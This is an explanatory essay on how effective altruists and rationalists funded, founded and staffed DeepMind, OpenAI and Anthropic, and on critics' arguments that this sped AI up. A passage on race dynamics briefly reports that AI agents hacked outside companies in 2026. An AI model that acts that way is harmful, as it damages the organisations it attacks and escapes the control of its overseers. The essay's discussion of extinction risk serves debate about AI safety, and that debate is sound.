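# Effective altruism and the acceleration of AI: what the community contributed, and whether it was justified

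## The community, the companies and why speed matters

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and to act on the answer. It began with charity for the world's poor. Many members later came to believe that advanced artificial intelligence might kill or permanently disempower everyone, and that hardly anyone was working to prevent it. They paid for research on the danger and urged others to make a career of it. People from the same circles also helped to fund, found and staff companies that now build the most capable AI systems. People in the movement began to argue about whether this had brought the danger closer and whether it was right to take that chance, and the dispute has since reached newspapers and governments.

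The movement's founding argument comes from the Australian philosopher Peter Singer, who asked readers in 1972 to imagine passing a drowning child. Most people agree that they should wade in to save the child, even if it ruins their clothes. Singer argued that distance makes no moral difference, so they should also give up comforts to save lives abroad. In 2007 Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld quit jobs in finance to launch GiveWell, which compares charities by the good they do. Two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord started Giving What We Can, whose members pledge to donate at least a tenth of their income, as The Standard's *Effective Altruism* recounts. MacAskill told Persuasion that people often choose a charity because a stranger asked them to in the street, though nobody would invest in a company for that reason.

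*Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's own introduction, estimates that tens of thousands of people in more than 70 countries apply these ideas. A 2024 survey cited by Nolan and Forlini (2026) in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* found that they are mostly male, with an average age of 32, and that about 70 percent lean left.

### How AI became a priority

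Effective altruists choose among the world's problems by asking how large each one is, how much extra effort would help, and how many people already work on it. The last test pushes them towards causes that others find odd, since popular causes already have supporters. AI risk was neglected, and even now *Effective altruism in depth* counts only a few thousand researchers working on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to further human values, against hundreds of thousands or perhaps millions making the systems more powerful. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, made the problem seem larger too. Extinction would kill the present generation and prevent all later ones, so on this view a small change in its probability can matter more than a large benefit to people now alive.

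Much of the worry about AI came from the rationalist community, which grew up online around the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and LessWrong, a forum for people who want to reason better. Yudkowsky has warned since the 2000s that superintelligent AI could wipe out humanity, and he founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which came to focus on that risk. The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the argument to a wider public in 2014 with his bestselling book *Superintelligence*. Rationalists and effective altruists share many members and a habit of putting probabilities on things, but they are distinct groups. A person can spend years on LessWrong without giving to charity, and plenty of effective altruists work on malaria and have no settled view about AI.

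By 2019 the movement's largest funder, Open Philanthropy, had a new team investigating the beliefs behind its priorities, especially those about powerful AI. Carlsmith (2025) describes joining the team in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. An early summary of the hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad". "Soon" refers to timelines, which are estimates of when AI of a given power will arrive, and shortening timelines means bringing that date forward.

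Effective altruism still supports causes other than AI. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said in Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) that AI safety now gets the most emphasis, but that global health and development has received much more money for many years. Praise or blame over AI therefore applies to one part of the movement, though an influential one.

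### The funder, the careers adviser and the companies

Coefficient Giving, a large EA-aligned grantmaker, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a way to give away the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, according to *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* in Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) reports that Coefficient has directed $336 million to alignment-focused safety research.

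80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on high-impact careers and runs a job board. It was founded in 2011 and is named after the number of hours in an average working life (Quillette, *How Effective Altruism Lost Its Way*, 2023).

Three frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general models, matter most here. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Elon Musk helped to create the company in 2015 to guard against the threat he saw in AI. Google DeepMind is Google's main AI laboratory and grew out of a London start-up that Google bought in 2014. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, left OpenAI with his future co-founders at the end of 2020, as he recounted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Many effective altruists have gone to work at each of these companies. Nolan and Forlini attribute this to a belief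 that AI could greatly benefit humanity and could also destroy it.

### Who counts as the community

Effective altruism has no leader and no membership roll. Signing a pledge, accepting a grant, attending a conference or posting on a forum connects a person to the movement a little, but does not establish whether they belong to it.

Anthropic's leaders are the hardest case and the most important. Daniela Amodei, the company's president and Dario's sister, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the terminology and thought it "a bit of an outdated term". Amanda Askell, an early employee, said that effective altruism was not a theme of the organisation. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, a March 2025 post on the movement's main online forum, contrasted these remarks with a list of connections. Dario Amodei was the 43rd person to sign the Giving What We Can pledge. He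 wrote a guest post for GiveWell's blog, and he shared a house with Karnofsky while serving as a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy. Karnofsky co-founded both GiveWell and Open Philanthropy and is married to Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January of that year.

An Anthropic employee who identifies as an effective altruist replied under the post that the *Wired* quotations were misleading in isolation. The employee thought the company was far more influenced by effective altruism than almost any other large firm, but far less than an actual EA organisation. That seems about right. Transformer found that nearly 30 Anthropic employees had registered for one EA conference in San Francisco in early 2026, more than twice as many as from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta's superintelligence lab combined. That is still a small number for a company with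 thousands of staff. Daniela Amodei has since drawn a comparison with politics, saying that a person can overlap with a political ideology without having a political affiliation.

The same employee added that much of the strongest opposition to Anthropic also comes from people associated with effective altruism. Any claim that "the community decided" something is therefore suspect, because some members were building the company while others were begging them to stop.

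Both friends and enemies of effective altruism have reasons to change who counts as part of it. The name became a liability in 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange of the prominent EA donor Sam Bankman-Fried, collapsed. A court later convicted him of fraud. *The soul of EA is in trouble* complains of a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now say only that they work on AI safety. MacAskill notes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* that the rise of a separate AI safety movement has led some people to regard effective altruism as a thing of the past.

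Opponents, by contrast, apply the effective altruist label broadly. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, report on a memo they obtained in which a political adviser to President Trump named both Amodeis among the people who built the EA network. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* applies the label even more broadly, tying people to the movement through old forum accounts, a 2016 conference talk and political donations that happened to match Anthropic's. By that standard, nearly everyone who has worked on AI risk is an effective altruist, so the label no longer helps explain what they do.

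A better test counts someone as acting as part of the community if, at the time, they worked for one of its organisations, spent its money, followed its advice or had publicly taken on its commitments, whatever they call themselves now. Dario Amodei met this test when he signed the pledge and advised Open Philanthropy. Musk did not meet it, because he had no comparable tie, though he shared the fear of AI and spoke at an EA conference in 2015. Rationalists such as Yudkowsky belong in the history of the ideas, whichever name they prefer. Some cases remain borderline, and the community gets a larger share of both credit and blame under this test than it would under self-description.

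### Capabilities, safety, races and replacements

Capabilities research is work whose main effect is to make AI systems able to do more. Safety research is work meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including by making them act as people intend. The same work can be both, because the first definition goes by effect and the second by purpose. Research meant to make AI safer may mainly make it more capable, and it can also make AI products easier to sell.

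Race dynamics are the pressure on competing developers to move faster and take less care because others might get there first. Curi and Caputo report that in September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined calls to slow AI development, after AI agents had hacked outside companies. But a company that slowed down alone would risk losing its lead, so even a worried executive has a reason to keep going until the others agree to stop.

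The counterfactual effect of an action is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Suppose a passer-by phones the fire brigade about a burning shed. If three neighbours have already phoned, the call changes nothing. If nobody else would have noticed for ten minutes, the call brings the fire brigade ten minutes sooner, which may save the house next to the shed. Either way, the passer-by cannot claim credit for all of the fire brigade's work.

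Replaceability is the degree to which someone else would have done the same work, or supplied the same money, anyway. A supermarket that loses a cashier hires another within days, while a village that loses its only doctor may wait a year. High replaceability reduces the difference a person makes, whether their work is good or bad, so it is unfair to use it to discount a job's harms but not its benefits.

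### Why an earlier arrival could be a harm

The argument against speeding up AI is that preparing for it takes time. Frontier AI companies aim to build general systems at least as capable as people. Such systems could cause a catastrophe if they arrive before researchers know how to control them and governments know how to regulate them. Anyone who brings the systems forward without bringing the preparations forward by as much therefore leaves the world less ready when they arrive.

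80,000 Hours' *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) applies this to jobs. The organisation thinks the overwhelming majority of roles at these companies probably speed up progress, including promoting products and courting investors as well as engineering. It calls the argument "very powerful", yet it also recommends these employers to some of its readers.

Even a modest acceleration could matter if the field of AI safety is growing. Suppose powerful AI is ten years away and the number of safety researchers doubles every two years. If AI arrives a year early, the field loses its final year, when it would have had the most researchers. If output is proportional to headcount, that year would have supplied about 30 percent of the decade's safety research, compared with 10 percent in a field of constant size. These figures are invented, but any growing field would lose time from the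 end, when it would have done the most research.

The argument holds only if the danger is real, preparation is useful and people use the extra time, and a critic can reject any of these assumptions. It also leaves out the harm a delay would do, such as by postponing medical advances, and some people argue that a slower start could make later progress more sudden and dangerous. Still, effective altruists who work on AI risk mostly accept that the danger is real and that preparation helps, and their longtermism implies that even a small rise in the chance of extinction matters a great deal. By the community's own standards, then, acceleration is a possible harm that its members have to justify.

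People who think the danger is imaginary don't share this complaint. Trump's allies attack effective altruism for spreading fear that could slow AI down. Williams (2026) attacks it from the opposite side in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, for having grown too close to the AI companies. Both charges can be true, because some members of such a loose community can speed AI up while others slow it down.

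Judging the effective altruism community's role in accelerating AI requires knowing first what its members did for the companies, and then how differently AI would have arrived without them. Only then can we ask whether they were right, given what they could have known. Even a large contribution may have changed little if other investors and engineers would have made it instead. And people who did hasten AI may still have chosen well if the gain in safety outweighed the time lost.

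## Money, founders, staff and ideas: what the community contributed

Effective altruists, and the rationalists before them, gave the AI companies money, introductions, researchers and board members. They also supplied the argument that somebody careful ought to build the technology. The money is the easiest contribution to trace because companies and funders announced most of it. Staff are harder to count, and influence is the hardest to trace, since a founder can read a warning about AI, agree with it, and start a company for some other reason.

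### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could do anything the human brain can do, at a time when few people were interested in AI of any kind. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), a New York Times history of the industry, reports that all three had some connection to Yudkowsky. Legg's was probably the closest. He knew of Yudkowsky's worries about superintelligence before the company existed, and he spent months reading and commenting on LessWrong. This may have led him to start an AI company, but that is only an inference, because he was already an AI researcher.

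Yudkowsky's institute ran the Singularity Summit, a conference for people who expected machines to overtake human intelligence. Hassabis spoke there in 2010 on "a systems neuroscience approach to building AGI", and DeepMind's page *Demis Hassabis* still lists the talk. According to Millicosm's *Book Review*, which summarizes Sebastian Mallaby's 2026 history of DeepMind, *The Infinity Machine*, Legg took Hassabis to the summit and introduced him to Yudkowsky, who introduced them both to the investor Peter Thiel.

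Metz and colleagues also credit Yudkowsky with introducing Hassabis to Thiel. Hassabis had prepared for a year to meet Thiel, and planned to use their shared love of chess to start a conversation at a cocktail party in Thiel's San Francisco house. Thiel and his firm soon invested £1.4 million, about $2.25 million, which made him DeepMind's first major investor. Hardly anyone else was offering money for AGI in 2010, so the introduction may have mattered, even though it was a small favour and Hassabis might have found another way to reach Thiel.

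Jaan Tallinn, who had made a fortune as a founding engineer of Skype, also came to DeepMind through Yudkowsky. He was sceptical about the danger of AI until he and Yudkowsky talked for four hours in an airport restaurant in March 2009, as Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023) recounts. He then became an investor in DeepMind and a director, which the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* confirms. His seat on the board may have mattered more than his money. Tallinn says that his fund missed the first round, joined the next two and ended up with about 1 percent, although some critics have written as though he and Thiel launched the company together. At the $650 million that Google offered for DeepMind, that stake would have been worth roughly $6.5 million.

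Musk also invested. Over lunch at SpaceX, he explained his plan to colonise Mars as a refuge from disasters on Earth, and Hassabis replied that superintelligent machines might follow people there and destroy them. Musk hadn't considered this, Metz and colleagues write, and he soon bought into DeepMind to be closer to the technology. Like Tallinn, he put money into an AI company because AI frightened him.

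DeepMind is older than most of the organised movement. When DeepMind was founded, Giving What We Can was about a year old and 80,000 Hours did not exist. The movement did not settle on the name "effective altruism" until 2011. LessWrong's *Book review* quotes Mallaby's description of Hassabis as "never part of the Singularity crowd". Some effective altruists therefore refuse any responsibility for DeepMind. Others reply that the movement takes credit for GiveWell, which is older still. They have a point, but GiveWell's founders, unlike DeepMind's, went on to build much of the later movement. The help DeepMind received came from rationalists, and effective altruism took on a share of the responsibility when it adopted their cause.

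### The founding of OpenAI

By 2015 worry about AI had spread well beyond LessWrong, in large part because of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Sam Altman, who then ran a programme for start-ups and is now OpenAI's chief executive, wrote about the danger early that year. *Sam Altman's 2015 blog posts Machine Intelligence* reproduces his argument that a superhuman machine might wipe out humanity without malice, by pursuing some goal of its own that used up resources people need. He called Bostrom's book the best thing he had seen on the topic. Musk also recommended it.

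From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit Tallinn had helped found the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico. *AI Conference* (Galef, 2015) described it as a chance for leading AI builders to meet experts in economics, law and ethics. According to the podcast episode *EP 7: The Scouts*, the people building AI and the people worried about it had mostly avoided one another until then, and each side tended to think the other crazy or reckless. Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever, a prominent machine learning researcher, attended alongside Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Musk.

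An open letter on research priorities followed the conference, and more than five thousand people signed it. One of its three drafters worked at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute. The institute reported that Musk would fund a $10 million research programme on AI's safety and future effects. In *An Astounding Year* (2015), MIRI predicted that some people would come to see the conference as the birthplace of the alignment field.

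Eleven months later Musk and Altman launched OpenAI, with Sutskever as research director. The evidence linking the company to the Puerto Rico conference is weaker than people on both sides of the dispute have suggested. Altman did not attend. Metz and colleagues instead begin the story at Musk's birthday party that July, where Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, called Musk a "specieist" for preferring humans to digital life. Musk dined with Altman and several researchers a few weeks later, and their conversation led to OpenAI.

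DeepMind's own safeguards also played a part in the creation of OpenAI. DeepMind's founders had sold to Google on the condition that an independent board would oversee their AGI work, and the board first met in August 2015 at SpaceX. Musk and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman attended, and both later backed OpenAI. Mallaby, quoted in LessWrong's review, writes that they listened to DeepMind's plans and then used what they heard to "double-cross" Hassabis.

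The conference brought several future participants together and made their fear more respectable, but nobody has shown that it led to the founding of OpenAI. The case that ideas influenced the founders is stronger. Musk and Altman both gave the danger of AI as a reason to build it themselves, and Altman had learned about that danger partly from Bostrom. Musk's fear had more than one source, though, including Hassabis, who later became his rival.

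OpenAI's founding money did not come from effective altruist funders. OpenAI named its donors as Musk, Altman, Hoffman, Thiel, the engineer Greg Brockman, the investor Jessica Livingston and three organisations, among them Amazon's cloud business. People who worried about AI disagreed about the launch. Future of Life Institute's *The AI Wars* (2015) listed it among the year's advances for safety. But an essay on Slate Star Codex, a blog that many rationalists and effective altruists read, attacked OpenAI's plan to share its technology with everyone. Future of Life Institute republished the essay as *Should AI Be Open*. The essay quoted an interview in which a journalist asked what would stop a "Dr. Evil" from using the technology. Musk called this an excellent question and said that he and his colleagues had debated it quite a bit.

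### Open Philanthropy's $30 million

The community's best-documented contribution to OpenAI was a grant of $10 million a year for three years. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended it in March 2017 and published its terms and reasons. The money was for general support, so OpenAI could spend it as it chose. In return, Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw its safety and governance work with one other director. He planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

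Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from the work the money paid for. It wanted to be close to organisations outside universities and government that employed top researchers, were advancing the state of the art and were trying to build transformative AI (roughly, AI that would change the world as much as the industrial revolution did). It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. It argued that such organisations could give safety researchers a good place to work and make their subject more respectable, and that they would help to shape policy if powerful AI seemed close.

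The grant was far larger than any other that Open Philanthropy had made to reduce risks from AI. Open Philanthropy justified its size by arguing that transformative AI might arrive within 20 years, and that if it did, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that only studied the risks. It also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead in such a field, and thought a close relationship would be useful in more possible futures than a single line of research. Open Philanthropy forecast OpenAI's importance well. But its reasoning supported getting close to whoever was likely to build powerful AI, and didn't show that they should build it.

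Open Philanthropy wrote that most of OpenAI's work went into advancing the state of the art, but it did not discuss whether its $30 million grant might bring dangerous systems closer. Given that possibility, its choice of general support is striking. OpenAI had first asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed the larger, unrestricted grant in response.

Open Philanthropy acknowledged that it had earlier disagreed with OpenAI, which began by stressing the wide distribution of AI. Open Philanthropy thought that companies might need to keep some breakthroughs secure to prevent accidents or misuse. It wrote that OpenAI's later statements had removed any clear disagreement, though it expected that others might arise. It promised informal reviews each year and a deeper one before any renewal. In the deeper review, it would assess whether OpenAI was a significant force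 for reducing risk, and whether the partnership was helping it to become one.

Open Philanthropy disclosed Karnofsky's ties to Dario Amodei, then an OpenAI researcher, and his engagement to Amodei's sister, Daniela. Paul Christiano, another OpenAI researcher, also lived with Karnofsky and advised the funder. Open Philanthropy wrote that its view of OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates rested largely on the opinions of its technical advisers, but it did not say which advisers it meant. The disclosure was honest, and more than many funders would have offered, but readers still could not tell how independent the judgement was of OpenAI, which received the money.

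Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made up somewhat over a fifth of all donations to OpenAI's nonprofit, and was nearly as much as Musk gave, if the nonprofit's reported receipts include the whole grant. The founders had announced $1 billion in commitments, but much less arrived. OpenAI (2024) put the receipts at under $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) gives Musk's total as $38 million.

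The grant also came at a difficult time. Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017, and Altman later testified that the organisation had been operating on very little money. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a live blog of their 2026 trial, OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million. The major donors that year included Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna funded Open Philanthropy's grants, and Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The live blog does not give the size of either gift, but if Good Ventures paid only that year's $10 million instalment, it provided about a fifth of the total. Donations of this size no longer mattered much after Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019.

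Tallinn offered to pay for safety research at OpenAI and met regularly with Amodei and others there, but Semafor reports that he put no money in.

OpenAI's researchers probably mattered more than the grant. Dario Amodei led the work on GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Semafor's sources say he was key to the company's direction and pushed forward the models that became ChatGPT. Christiano invented a method of training AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour, which OpenAI later used to make its language models more helpful. Both men advised Open Philanthropy while working for OpenAI, so it is reasonable to count their work as the community's. But the community did not supply them as it supplied the grant, because Amodei had already worked on AI at Google and both men were at OpenAI before the $30 million arrived.

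### Anthropic

Amodei thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. He and other researchers asked the board to remove Altman, according to five people who spoke to Metz and colleagues, and they left when this failed. In 2021 a group of about 15 engineers and scientists created Anthropic.

They took a great deal of expertise with them. In its first funding announcement, Anthropic (2021) listed its team's earlier research, including GPT-3, learning from human preferences, and scaling laws (formulas for predicting how much a model will improve with more data and computing power). It also listed *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, an early agenda for safety research. The team had worked on both safety and capabilities before Anthropic was founded.

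In May 2021, Anthropic announced a $124 million round led by Tallinn. The other investors included Moskovitz, James McClave, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a foundation that has since become Polaris Ventures, according to the EA Forum. Anthropic did not publish how much each investor paid, so although people from the community led the round, their share of it is unclear.

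Tallinn told Semafor that his philosophy was to "displace money that doesn't care", but he had mixed feelings about Anthropic. A company focused on safety seemed good to him, but he also called it "proliferation", because one more competitor might speed up development, a worry that later critics also raised. He discussed the investment with Yudkowsky and with Nate Soares, who ran MIRI, before going ahead. Wei Dai, a writer well known on LessWrong, turned down a chance to invest, partly because he did not want to signal approval of Anthropic's plans.

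Tallinn did not want a board seat himself. He argued for giving one to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, as someone who would represent Tallinn's concerns. Muehlhauser joined the board and has since left it.

The largest early investment in Anthropic came from FTX. Bankman-Fried led a 2022 round in which the company raised a further $580 million. Two of his senior colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, also took part, along with Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. According to Tallinn, FTX was not in the first round and bought about $500 million of non-voting shares later, when the company was already well under way. Anthropic's two announcements support this order of events, though some histories list Bankman-Fried with Tallinn and Moskovitz as an original backer.

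On these figures, FTX supplied about 86 percent of the second round and 71 percent of the two rounds together. Most of Anthropic's early capital therefore came from the most celebrated donor in effective altruism at the time, though his shares gave him no vote. Outside investment soon far exceeded his. Google invested $300 million, and Metz and colleagues report later investments of $4 billion from Amazon and $2 billion more from Google. The community's investors were central to Anthropic for about two years.

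The table lists the community's main contributions and, in the last column, what is undocumented or disputed about each. Whether any of them changed the pace of AI is a separate question, which depends on who else would have paid.

| Date | Who | Contribution | Source | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yudkowsky | Introduced DeepMind's founders to Thiel, who invested £1.4 million | Metz and colleagues | Whether they would have met Thiel anyway |
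| Before 2014 | Tallinn | Invested in DeepMind and joined its board | Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | His influence as a director |
| January 2015 | Future of Life Institute | Held the Puerto Rico conference | Galef | Whether it helped to cause OpenAI |
| March 2017 | Open Philanthropy | Granted OpenAI $30 million over three years; Karnofsky joined the board | Open Philanthropy | What the board seat achieved |
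| 2018 | Alameda Research | Donated to OpenAI | *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* | The sum |
| May 2021 | Tallinn, Moskovitz and others | Invested $124 million in Anthropic | Anthropic | How much each paid |
| 2022 | Bankman-Fried and others | Invested $580 million in Anthropic, about $500 million of it from FTX | Anthropic | How much the others paid |

### Anthropic's early staff

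People on the movement's forum often say that most of Anthropic's first employees were effective altruists. This may well be true, but there seems to be no public count. Among journalists, Metz and colleagues come closest to supporting the claim when they write that the plan was to build AI the way the effective altruists thought it should be built, with very tight controls. They describe the founders' intentions, but not how many of them had signed a pledge or worked for an EA organisation. Dario Amodei had documented commitments of this kind. For most of the other founders, the public evidence consists of friendships, shared concerns and old forum accounts.

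The company was so small that a few people could greatly change the proportion of effective altruists on its staff. It had about 15 people at the start and around 40 when it announced the FTX round. A dozen effective altruists would have been most of the original staff but less than a third of the staff at the time of the announcement. Whatever the share was in 2021, it has probably fallen a long way now that the company employs thousands.

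The investors may also have helped with hiring. Tallinn thinks it plausible that Anthropic's founders attracted some of their first recruits by pointing to backers who shared their concerns, though he isn't sure. He is more confident that the founders could have raised the same money elsewhere, perhaps at a better price, and believes they chose investors like him to keep the profit motive out of their early strategy. If he is right, Anthropic needed the community's money less than it needed staff, some of whom joined because they trusted its investors.

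## The case that the community did more harm than good

Two groups of critics blame effective altruists and rationalists for making AI more dangerous, but agree on little else. Dissenters within these communities share the fear that AI could cause human extinction, and complain that fellow members helped build the technology they feared. Outside critics, mostly academics who study technology and society, think much of the harm came from the fear itself.

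### The dissenters

Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace run Lightcone, the organisation that maintains LessWrong. In August 2021 they opened an office in Berkeley for people working on threats to humanity's survival and on other effective altruist or rationalist projects. They closed it about a year and a half later and published some of their internal messages as *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* (2023). One passage, which *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* reproduces, credits alignment ideas and the effective altruist and rationalist communities with a "pretty substantial role" in the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. It adds, with considerable uncertainty, that a world without any of the three companies would feel better, and that the communities seem to have brought powerful AI a good deal closer.

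The messages date from January 2023, less than three months after FTX collapsed, and the scandal shaped the argument. Habryka and Pace argue that supporting Anthropic made sense only for someone who trusted its leaders, since otherwise it was just one more competitor in an arms race. But the community had also trusted FTX's leaders, and Habryka and Pace admit they were only marginally better at judging the character of Anthropic's. They also complain of plans justified by "naive consequentialism", which means doing whatever seems likely to bring the best results while neglecting ordinary rules such as honesty. Their post includes a guess that Christiano's method of training on human feedback removed an obstacle to selling language models and so drew a great deal of investment into AI.

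This testimony deserves some weight, because Habryka and Pace had worked for years on behalf of the people they were criticising. But they offered a judgement without setting out the history behind it. One reader replied that the claim was definitely true of Anthropic, but that important people having met at EA events was far from proof that OpenAI would not otherwise exist. That reply fits the record, since the community's part in founding Anthropic is much better documented than any part it had in launching OpenAI.

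Remmelt Ellen, who had supported research teams at the training programme AI Safety Camp, made a far more detailed case in 2025. He called Anthropic's early researchers "moderate accelerationists" and objected to five things they did.

The case begins with the community's work at OpenAI. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and others published the human-feedback method, which later made language models pleasant enough to sell. In January 2020 a group that included most of Anthropic's future co-founders published the scaling laws, from which every competitor could learn how much it would gain by building bigger models. GPT-3 followed, and its release to paying customers got the attention of researchers at other companies. Ellen thinks people who wanted more time for safety had no good reason to publish any of this.

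Ellen considers three defences of this work and rejects them all. The first is that somebody else would soon have done it. Ellen replies that Google invented the transformer, the design behind these models, yet its head of AI research could not persuade executives to spend much more on language models even after GPT-3. Google treated them as urgent only after ChatGPT. The second defence is that careful people should get ahead and use the lead to make the models safe. But OpenAI published its methods and sold GPT-3 through Microsoft sooner than Amodei wanted, so there was little lead to use. The third is that holding back while computer chips improve would only make the eventual jump more sudden. Ellen answers that any company in a race can use this excuse, and that Altman used it, then asked the United Arab Emirates to invest heavily in making more chips.

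Ellen next objects to the founding of Anthropic, which he sees as part of a pattern. The founders of an AI company talk about danger, which helps them recruit worried engineers and raise their first money. The company then comes to depend on a technology giant for computing power, and its promises weaken. He thinks this has happened roughly three times.

His third objection is to Anthropic's lobbying. In 2023 the company published a Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the safeguards its models require as they grow more capable, and encouraged governments to build on such policies. Ellen thinks this let companies write their own rules and delay real ones. In California, a bill called SB 1047 would have required developers of the largest future models to take "reasonable care" to prevent critical harms. Anthropic asked legislators to remove the parts that allowed enforcement before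 any harm had occurred, and gave the bill lukewarm support after they amended it. The bill's backers welcomed even that support, but the governor vetoed the bill.

Ellen also condemns Anthropic's military work, including a 2024 partnership with the data company Palantir and a $200 million defence contract. He accuses the company of campaigning about risks it can address cheaply, such as chatbots giving advice on bioweapons, while avoiding those that would cost it money, such as writers losing income to AI. He is not very sure that cost explains this choice.

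The lobbying and the military contracts may be wrong, but they have little to do with how fast AI arrived. Ellen rests his verdict on the work at OpenAI and the founding of Anthropic, which in his view sped up AI so much that nothing done later could make up for it. He does not weigh the safety research in any detail, because he doubts that anyone can ever control AGI well enough. If he is right about that, safety research has almost no value and every month of acceleration is a loss. Readers who think the problem is hard but solvable still have to weigh the research against the acceleration themselves. An Anthropic employee who joined in 2021 replied that many of Ellen's factual claims were wrong and that the essay was one-sided, but gave few details.

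### "Nobody has a plan"

Yudkowsky, Soares and others at MIRI argue that nobody has a workable plan for aligning a machine smarter than people. Making one safe takes far more work than making it function, and the leading companies devote most of their resources to making it function. The companies will therefore probably get it working before they can make it safe, and a researcher who joins one of them to work on safety doesn't change that.

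MIRI also argues that companies have strong commercial reasons to favour safety research that improves the next product or reassures people that it is fine to continue. Research that might show they should stop gets little support inside the company. A safety researcher who joins one of these companies may therefore do exactly the work they came to do and still mostly help the company build AI.

Software engineers often ask one writer who holds this view whether they should work at a frontier company, and the writer always says no. An employee who hopes to steer the company would have to reach a position of influence without adopting its outlook, push it to act against its financial interests, and survive the backlash. Someone who plans to blow the whistle may never learn the most important secrets, because companies reserve them for senior staff. Whistleblowers also usually get only one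 chance, and there may be no obvious moment to take it.

The writer also disputes the excuse that "if I don't do it, someone worse will". It holds only if the newcomer would do no more than a replacement to make AI powerful, would do noticeably more to make it safe, and could do nothing more useful elsewhere. The last assumption seems weakest to the writer, who thinks governments urgently need people to prepare for a halt. The writer credits Anthropic and Google DeepMind with landmark safety research and would like to see more of it, but doesn't expect one extra researcher to improve the odds much.

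The case against working at AI companies depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. Someone who thinks present methods have a fair chance of working, or can improve step by step alongside the models, could accept nearly everything MIRI reports about the companies and still take a job at one. The case is also stronger against engineers who make models more powerful than against people who test them for danger, since a company that hires no testers may release its models untested.

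Employees and founders often say that stopping would achieve nothing because a rival would carry on. *A frontier AI company should shut down* challenges this by imagining a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars that closes because it has concluded its product might kill everyone. Governments would find that hard to ignore, and rivals who say they would prefer to slow down would lose an excuse. No company has tried this, so both the size of the effect and the claim that a rival would carry on are guesses.

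### Money, talent, credibility and the idea itself

The dissenters' complaint combines several ways of speeding up AI, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

Money is the community's easiest contribution to trace and probably the one that mattered least. Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who spent ten years in these circles before turning against them, writes in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) that Tallinn put $25 million into Anthropic, which would be about a fifth of the first round. Torres asks why people who are so afraid of a race keep funding it. Tallinn doubts that Anthropic needed his money. He also treats his shares as a hedge, because he spends the proceeds on AI safety and the shares should be worth most if AI moves fast, which is when safety work will need the money most. This is sensible if his investment did little to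 speed up AI, but if it did a lot, his profits are repairing only part of the damage the investment caused.

Talented people are harder to replace. In 2019 few researchers believed strongly enough in much larger language models to stake a company's budget on them. If Ellen is right about Google's hesitation, the people at OpenAI who took that risk may have ended the hesitation early. Some effective altruists reply that if everyone who fears AI stays away, the companies will hire people who don't and slow down only slightly. This is a better defence of an ordinary engineer today, who competes with many qualified applicants, than of the few people who led the work on GPT-3. It is less clear that the community deserves the blame for what those few did, since Amodei, for one, might have built the same models if effective altruism had never existed.

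The community also improved the companies' reputations. Ellen argues that Open Philanthropy's grant made OpenAI respectable to safety researchers who had been sceptical of it. He borrows the term "tractability-washing" for implying that safety research will catch up with the larger models a company is building. His example is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. Researchers promoted it as a way to make sense of models that nobody understood, while their colleagues built larger ones that were harder to understand.

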